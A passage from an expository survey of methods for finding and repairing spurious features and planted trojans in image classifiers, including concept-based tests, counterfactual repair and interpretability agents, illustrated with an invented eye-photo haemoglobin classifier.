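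TextCAVs is the most interesting entry because it is a named-concept method. It works like TCAV but gets its vectors from words instead of example images, using a linear map from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's activations. A language model supplied the vocabulary by listing words related to each ImageNet class.

Many words in such a long list are naturally related to the class. To remove them, TextCAVs calculated the same sensitivities for an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked the words by the difference between the two networks. "Carrot" stood out for the class "drum" because only the network with the trojans linked carrots to drums.

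A named-concept method can therefore find a fault nobody has suggested, if its list of concepts is long enough. But this approach needs a clean network for comparison, which RFLA-Gen2 also used. An ordinary network is enough when the fault is a trojan. However, if a wolf classifier learned to rely on snow from its training photographs, another classifier trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the same thing. The difference between the two would then be close to zero, and "snow" would drop down the list.

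All four secrets were objects with ordinary names. On the original trojans, Casper and colleagues report that people could now identify every patch and natural object with the help of at least one method, but still struggled to identify the styles. They suggest that either current methods can't depict the styles well or survey participants can't interpret them.

### Extracted concepts against a plain grid of images

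Sixt and colleagues ran the most direct test of exploratory methods on planted faults. They created images of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also made the animals' colour and the shape of their body parts partly predictive of the class. They changed one property at a time to measure its effect on the classifier. The classifier's prediction changed for 41.7% of the images when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour, and 3.9% when they changed the shape.

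In the main study, 240 people judged which properties were relevant to the classifier. One group saw concepts extracted with a version of the factorisation method behind ICE, another saw counterfactual images, and a third saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A smaller study had already shown that people struggled to find both planted biases with the grid, so the other methods had room to do better.

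People did better with the grid than with the extracted concepts. Overall, they did about as well with the counterfactual images as with the grid, though they identified some properties more accurately with the counterfactual images. This is a poor result for methods that take much more work than sorting images by score.

The concepts were at a disadvantage for three reasons. This classifier's activations included negative values, so the researchers had to allow negative amounts, which an earlier comparison had linked to concepts that people find hard to recognise. The five concepts they showed were only weakly correlated with the classifier's score, at 0.21 to 0.34. The position of the legs relative to the body is also difficult to show by highlighting regions, although real faults can involve such relationships too.

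The counterfactuals had an unusual advantage because the classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its activations back into an image without a separate generator. If $z$ is the activation of an image and the logit is $w \cdot z + b$, adding $\alpha w$ to $z$ raises the logit by exactly $\alpha\, w \cdot w$, and running the network backwards produces the edited image. This removes the risk that a generator leaves out a feature the classifier uses. People still did no better with the counterfactuals than with the grid, which suggests that interpreting the edits was part of the problem. A single edit could change the legs, colour and shape together.

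*When more precision is worse* (2026) explains that backgrounds may be especially hard to spot in concept images because they appear together with everything else in the scene, whereas a small, isolated patch draws attention to the feature. People have to notice that the background recurs across several images and then decide that it shouldn't matter.

### Ranking extracted concepts by the errors they explain

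An algorithm could do some of this work by picking out suspicious concepts. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, extract concepts for each class as CRAFT does, then look at the images the classifier gets wrong. For each image, they change the activations slightly in the direction that would correct the answer and record which concepts appear or disappear.

Suppose a classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds. When it misses a waterbird, the bird itself is in the picture, so the correction should mainly add water. When it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the correction should remove water. The score for a concept is

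$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}),$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed waterbirds for which the correction activates the concept, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of false waterbirds for which it removes the concept. In an invented example, a water concept is active in 10 of 100 missed waterbirds before the correction and 80 afterwards, which gives 0.7. Among 50 false waterbirds, it is active in 45 before and 15 afterwards, which gives 0.6. The score is 0.65, above the 0.55 that the researchers use as a threshold.

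On Waterbirds, the extraction reliably produced at least one concept made up mostly of background, provided it was set to find ten or more concepts and used patches about 50 pixels wide. The concepts that scored above the threshold were usually background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points without retraining, which is good evidence that the classifier had been using them.

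The results were weaker on CelebA, where the planted fault linked blond hair to gender. The flagged concepts had an average correlation with gender of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. Gender affects many parts of a photograph, so there may be no single patch that represents it. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised accuracy on the worst group by up to 10.4 points, so they seem to have mattered even if they did not represent gender alone.

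This method needs no list of possible faults, but it does need labelled images that the classifier gets wrong. The researchers also chose the threshold using datasets with known faults, and checked the concepts against those faults. They didn't test whether someone could identify the fault from the concept images alone.

### Automating the whole search

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a language-model agent that searches for features a classifier may depend on. SAIA proposes a feature, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its guess. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the feature. If the classifier's scores for the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA starts another round.

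The researchers built 130 models with known faults to test SAIA. Each one combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute. A "bird" model, for example, might lower its score unless the bird is on a beach. A language model then compared SAIA's conclusions with those of three simpler methods. When the faulty model depended strongly on the attribute, the language model judged SAIA's conclusions closer to the truth about 60% of the time. SAIA also made discoveries in existing models, including that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

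SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an agent built on a current model would probably do better. But its failures with multiple faults point to a problem with the procedure. When a model needed two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only 20%. Li and colleagues think it stopped searching once it found one. A person who found snow could easily stop too early as well.

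The benchmark also favours faults that people can describe. The researchers described most of the attributes to the second model in words, so their models can't depend on a scanner pattern that no one can describe. An experiment with planted faults always reflects the faults its designers thought of, and a method that succeeds with beaches and wooden benches may not succeed with the grain of an X-ray.

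Researchers can also use generated images to measure a fault that someone has already identified. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, with ten different degrees of association between the disease and the view from which the X-ray was taken. Changing the view in each test image exposed the classifiers' dependence on it where accuracy alone did not. When the researchers used generated images to retrain a classifier, they tested it with a different generator, because it might have learned to handle only the first generator's edits.

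### Faults that are not there

A method that flags everything would find every planted fault, so a fair test also needs classifiers without the fault. When Vitry and colleagues applied the waterbird method to unbiased classifiers of coloured digits, no concept scored above 0.7. But their threshold is 0.55, so this result doesn't rule out false alarms.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (*ICON decomposition*, 2026) tested named-concept methods for false alarms by adding a dark circular frame, like the view through a microscope, to images of skin lesions. One classifier was trained on images without the frame, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They tested this classifier on sets of images in which the frame appeared more and more often with melanoma. Scores based on CAVs remained high throughout. A linear classifier trained to detect the frame in the activations gave it more importance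 as the association grew stronger, even though the image classifier was the same each time.

This casts doubt on the earlier conclusion that TCAV gives few false alarms. The two studies use different scores, but both scores depend on CAVs, which can fail to separate concepts that often appear together.

ICON, the researchers' own method, avoids this by analyzing all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the class, and assigns any shared variation to whichever contributes most. It gave the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of the clean classifier. In classifiers trained with the frame on up to 90% of the melanomas, the frame's share at the output rose to 43%.

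ICON also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large unexplained share may mean that the classifier has learned something missing from the list, or that it represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. Either possibility gives the investigator a reason to keep looking, which the TCAV scores for the wrist and finger joints did not provide.

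## Combining a broad search with a specific test

If an investigator finds a large unexplained share with ICON, the list of concepts may be incomplete, but the result doesn't show what to add. A broad search can supply candidates, and a specific test can show whether the classifier relies on them. A sensible order is to survey the features the classifier responds to, name a candidate, build a concept set for it, test it on fresh images, change or remove the feature, and repair the classifier if necessary. The early steps can suggest a fault but don't reliably confirm it, so the investigator shouldn't report one before changing or removing the feature.

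### From a suspicion to a candidate

Suppose a clinic wants to use a classifier that predicts low haemoglobin from photographs of the front of the eye. A doctor suspects that the classifier uses makeup, much as Lang and colleagues' panel came to suspect eyeliner. An investigator could test the concept "makeup" straight away, but a concept set that mixed eyeliner, mascara, eye shadow and foundation could hide the effect of any one of them.

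A broad search can narrow the doctor's suspicion and may reveal something the doctor hasn't thought of. The easiest method is to view a grid of photographs sorted by score, which helped people at least as much as extracted concepts did in Sixt and colleagues' study. In this invented case, dark upper lids are common among the high-scoring photographs. The investigator then trains a generator to suit the classifier and finds three attributes that raise the score: a darker line along the upper lid, a paler inner lid and a weaker reflection of the flash.

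Two people should name each attribute independently. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a search for spurious signals in ImageNet classifiers, requires its two labellers to agree. It contrasts this with an earlier project in which five people voted on each neuron. In that project, four neurons for the class "groom" responded to nearly the same images, but the voters marked three as spurious and one as a real part of the class, mostly by votes of 3 to 2.

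If one person writes "eyeliner" and the other writes "thick lashes", both names go on the list, and the next step is to tell them apart.

### Matching for age and sex

If the investigator collects photographs of eyes with and without eyeliner, nearly all the first group will be women and many of the second will be men, so the resulting CAV could represent sex. The investigator should therefore pair each photograph with eyeliner with one without it, from a patient of the same sex and age, taken with the same camera. Some of the eyes without eyeliner should have thick lashes. TCAV can then show, after the usual significance test, whether eyeliner consistently raises the score. A null result would make eyeliner a less urgent candidate but wouldn't rule it out.

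The next test uses photographs from neither the classifier's training data nor the survey. *Spurious Features Everywhere* looks for images that show a suspected feature but no part of the class object, and that four ImageNet classifiers still assign to the class. For a disease, the nearest equivalent is a patient who has the feature and a normal blood test. In the invented case, 1,000 new patients have normal haemoglobin, and 200 of the 500 women wear eyeliner. The table gives the classifier's average output, where a higher number means a higher predicted likelihood of low haemoglobin.

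| Comparison | With eyeliner | Without eyeliner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Women only | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Women matched by age | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

More than half the original difference came from sex and age. The men averaged only 0.04, so the classifier gives healthy women higher scores than healthy men even when nobody wears eyeliner. That difference deserves a separate investigation. The remaining 0.04 might come from eyeliner, or from foundation or something else that wearers have in common.

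### Changing the feature

To separate these explanations, the investigator photographs 40 volunteers with and without eyeliner, in random order. Each volunteer's age, sex and haemoglobin are then the same in both pictures. A third picture with transparent liner shows whether the classifier is responding to eyelid redness caused by applying the liner.

The investigator should decide beforehand how small a change would be unimportant, say 0.01. Suppose eyeliner raises the output by 0.002 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error is $0.02/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.003, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.008. Because the whole interval lies within 0.01 of zero, the investigator could stop testing eyeliner, even if the TCAV score was high, provided that large rises in some volunteers weren't cancelling out large falls in others. With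 only five volunteers, the same average would have an interval from about −0.02 to 0.03, which is too wide to show whether the effect is unimportant. Either way, the flash reflection still needs testing.

Some features cannot be physically removed. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses a diffusion model to edit a real photograph in ways that raise or lower the activation of a suspect neuron. For the class "fiddler crab", raising one neuron's activation strengthened the sandy background, and lowering it removed the sand. Such an edit helps to confirm what the neuron represents, but the investigator still has to measure how much the class score changes and check that only the sand changed.

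### Repairing the classifier

If the volunteers' scores instead rise by 0.05 with eyeliner, the classifier needs repair, and the edited images can help. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). For each training image, CFKD generates a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to the other class. A teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the edit changed the property that really defines the class. The new image gets the new label if it did and keeps the original label if only something else changed. The researchers retrain the classifier with these images and repeat the process.

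For a blond-hair classifier, the first counterfactuals added or removed makeup. After the repair, they changed the hair. The table shows accuracy averaged over four groups: both classes, each with and without the spurious signal.

| Task | Spurious signal | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
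| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles in rats | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, although the other methods had perfect group labels and CFKD had none. It also worked on the squares and smiles tasks when every training image followed the spurious pattern, which leaves no rare groups for other methods to reweight.

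However, most of these experiments used a teacher model trained on data without the artificial correlation. An investigator with such data could train a better classifier on it directly. The researchers tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation, and the feedback improved the classifier. When a teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the teacher's judgements matter, not just the extra images.

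The generator matters too. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with DiME, accuracy on the tissue images fell to 48.4%, below the unrepaired classifier.

Labelling the edited photographs is a further difficulty with the haemoglobin classifier. A photograph with added eyeliner can safely keep its label, because eyeliner doesn't change the blood. But no teacher, not even a doctor, could confidently label a photograph edited to show a paler inner eyelid, so the investigator should leave those edits out of the retraining. Once the classifier is retrained, new volunteers should repeat the test with both eyeliner and mascara, because the classifier may now rely on a different sign of sex.

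### Where to start

The best starting point depends on what the investigator has and what someone wants to know.

| | Named concepts | Captions of errors | Extracted concepts | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Examples, labels or words for each concept; usually access to activations and gradients | Labelled images, including some the classifier gets wrong | Images and access to activations | Usually many images and access to gradients; some methods need only scores |
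| Cost | Minutes of computing, but much longer to collect good examples | About half an hour of computing for 20,000 images | Computing, then a person's time to name each concept | Minutes with general-purpose models, weeks to train a new generator |
| Form of result | A number for each concept and class | Ranked words or sentences | Groups of image pieces, or directions with example images | Edited images and changes in score |
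| Typical failure | The examples share something besides the concept | The captioning model has no word for the feature | A rare feature disappears or merges with another | The edit changes several things, or the generator can't draw the feature |
| Meaning of a null result | These examples had no consistent effect; other concepts remain untested | No describable feature stood out among the errors | The method may not have isolated the feature | The generator may not have drawn the feature, or nobody recognised it |

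If a regulator asks about one feature, the investigator should start with a named-concept method, because the answer has to concern that feature. The investigator should then use matched photographs and a direct edit to measure how much the output changes, since the regulator will want to know that too.

In a new domain, an exploratory method should come first. Extracting concepts is quicker than training a special generator, but experts may find the generator's edited images easier to interpret. Captions are a poor start if the classifier makes few mistakes, because they rely on errors. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) avoids this problem by having people inspect the five features most important to each class, whether or not these features cause mistakes.

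When there are few images, training a generator is unlikely to work, as DeGrave and colleagues found with 282 photographs. A named-concept test is still possible, since Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept for TCAV. The investigator can also look at every image in a sorted grid.

If only the classifier's outputs are visible, TCAV and the extraction methods cannot be used. The investigator can either describe the errors in words, if enough of them are labelled, or edit photographs and record the scores. Editing is better for testing a particular suspicion.

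### Extracted concepts that users can adjust

In the eye example, the investigator finds a feature with one method and changes it with another. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisCoIN, which does both with the same set of concepts. VisCoIN keeps an existing classifier and image generator fixed and trains three small networks. The first converts the classifier's activations into 64 or 256 unlabelled concepts. The second predicts the class from a weighted sum of these concepts. The third translates the concepts into the generator's input, so that the generator can redraw the photograph.

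To see what a concept means, the user multiplies its strength by up to 3 or 4 and looks at what changes in the redrawn picture. For example, strengthening one concept enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. The pictures become less reliable with larger multipliers.

VisCoIN classified images of 200 bird species correctly 79.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the original classifier. When the researchers removed every concept that contributed more than a tenth as much as the strongest one, the probability of the predicted class typically fell by 0.25, compared with 0.03 when they removed the same number of concepts at random. They also trained detectors to tell whether a concept had been turned up or switched off in a redrawn picture. For birds, the detectors were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for the better of two earlier methods, so each concept tended to change different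 pictures in a similar way.

But Parekh and colleagues measured the fall in probability using VisCoIN's own predictions, not those of the original classifier. Two models can be equally accurate for different reasons, so an investigator should also run the redrawn pictures through the original classifier. A concept can also combine several features, as when one concept in an age classifier combined squinting with having a beard.

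### Erasing several concepts at once

Testing concepts one at a time can miss that a classifier depends on several of them together. Suppose the eye classifier predicts low haemoglobin whenever the evidence adds up to 3 or more, and in one photograph eyeliner contributes 2, a pale lid 2 and a weak flash reflection 1. Removing any one of these leaves at least 3, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone, even though removing any two would change the prediction.

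In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such combinations. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when every other concept on the list is erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. In the example, every pair of features is both an abductive and a contrastive explanation.

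The method translates the classifier's activation into CLIP's space, erases concepts there and translates the result back. The erasure has to leave the other concepts unchanged, which is difficult when their directions overlap. For example, in the activation $(2, 1)$, two concepts with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ both have a strength of 2. Setting the first number to zero erases the first concept but also reduces the second to 0.8. One of the three erasure procedures that the researchers tested instead gives $(0, 2.5)$, which erases the first concept and keeps the second at 2.

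A list of 300 words has far too many combinations to test them all. The researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer, which greatly reduces the number of checks. They report evidence that this assumption usually holds, but it would fail for a wolf classifier if restoring "collar" changed "wolf" to "husky".

They then looked for explanations shared by many images, such as all the trucks that a classifier got wrong. In each of the four groups they examined most closely, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one of the erasure procedures. Sets of one or two concepts generally covered more images than larger sets.

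The results can contain surprises because the list is long and general. For ships, one of the most common explanations combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a way to detect spurious signals, but they also suspect that poor translation into CLIP's space explains some of them. "Sausage" might stand for a long, rounded shape. An investigator should check this by looking at the ships the explanation applies to before calling "sausage" a fault.

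### Labelled and unlabelled features together

A sparse autoencoder may learn one feature for eyeliner, split it across several, or miss it. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for concepts the user has named and leaves 36 others free. A vision-language model labels whether each named concept is present in an image, and a segmentation model marks where. The researchers first train the named features on these labels, then freeze them and train the free features to reconstruct the rest of the activation. In the eye example, eyeliner could have its own feature, while a free one might pick up the flash reflection.

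The researchers tested the named features on faces whose sex a classifier had got wrong. For men labelled as women, they raised "beard" and "Adam's apple" to their maximum and passed the rebuilt activation through the remaining layers, which corrected many of the errors. This shows that the named features can control the output. The evidence for the free features is much thinner, consisting of a few examples the researchers found by hand. Ding and colleagues warn that wrong labels could impose a false interpretation on the classifier, and that the method suits objects with a location better than textures or properties of the whole image.

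El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and assign every feature to a label in advance. They used this method to edit the text representations that guide an image generator. The edits changed hair colour correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though some also altered other details. The method has no free features, so it cannot discover new concepts, and they did not test it on a classifier.

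SemanticLens instead makes the neurons of an existing classifier searchable. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that most strongly activate each neuron, crop them to the relevant part and average their CLIP embeddings. Thirty images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user can then type "eyeliner" and find the neuron with the highest value of

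$$s(\text{eyeliner}, n) - s(\text{blank}, n),$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $n$ is the neuron's average embedding and "blank" is a text template with no concept in it. SemanticLens also links each neuron to its example images and its contribution to individual predictions.

An investigator can also start by listing valid and spurious concepts. SemanticLens then sorts the neurons into those that match a valid concept, those that match a spurious one and those that match neither. Dreyer and colleagues point out that TCAV leaves this last group unexamined. The investigator could start with the unmatched neurons that contribute most to the score. But a neuron that responds to both eyeliner and spectacle frames would have an average embedding between the two, so it might match neither word well.

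### Agents that run the experiments

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes an open-ended description of each neuron from the image regions that activate it. MILAN needs no fixed list of labels, but it doesn't test its descriptions. MAIA, an agent presented by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), tests its descriptions with experiments. It uses a vision-language model to write small programs that find the images a neuron responds to, generate or edit others, and measure the response. For example, if a neuron responds to a dog in a bow tie, MAIA can put the bow tie on a child and check whether the neuron still responds.

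The researchers gave MAIA a classifier of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against a particular background in training. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A new final layer that used only these neurons correctly classified 83.7% of dogs shown against changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%, and using MILAN's descriptions gave 78.6%. MAIA therefore seems to have found something through its experiments that was missing from MILAN's descriptions, without any images that broke the link between breed and background.

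MAIA still needed supervision. Its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object, and MAIA tended to favour its existing hypothesis or draw conclusions from too few images. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a fault may exist even if MAIA finds no evidence of it.

SAIA, the later agent from the previous section, usually stops after two to four rounds of testing. It had an advantage over MAIA because it checked its conclusions on new images. When a model required two attributes at once, MAIA never found both. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) divides the work between an agent that finds sparse-autoencoder features and one that tests hypotheses about them, but it studies language models.

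SAIA needs only a classifier's scores, so it could investigate the haemoglobin classifier even if the developer kept the network secret. It did less well when the planted fault contradicted common associations, as when an apron detector gave higher scores to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the associations learned by SAIA's language model may limit which hypotheses SAIA considers. Such associations could also spoil a test of eyeliner. An image generator asked for eyes with eyeliner would probably draw mostly young women, while the eyes without eyeliner might belong to people of any age or sex. The scores would then differ even if the classifier did not use eyeliner, unless someone told the agent to match the two groups for age and sex.
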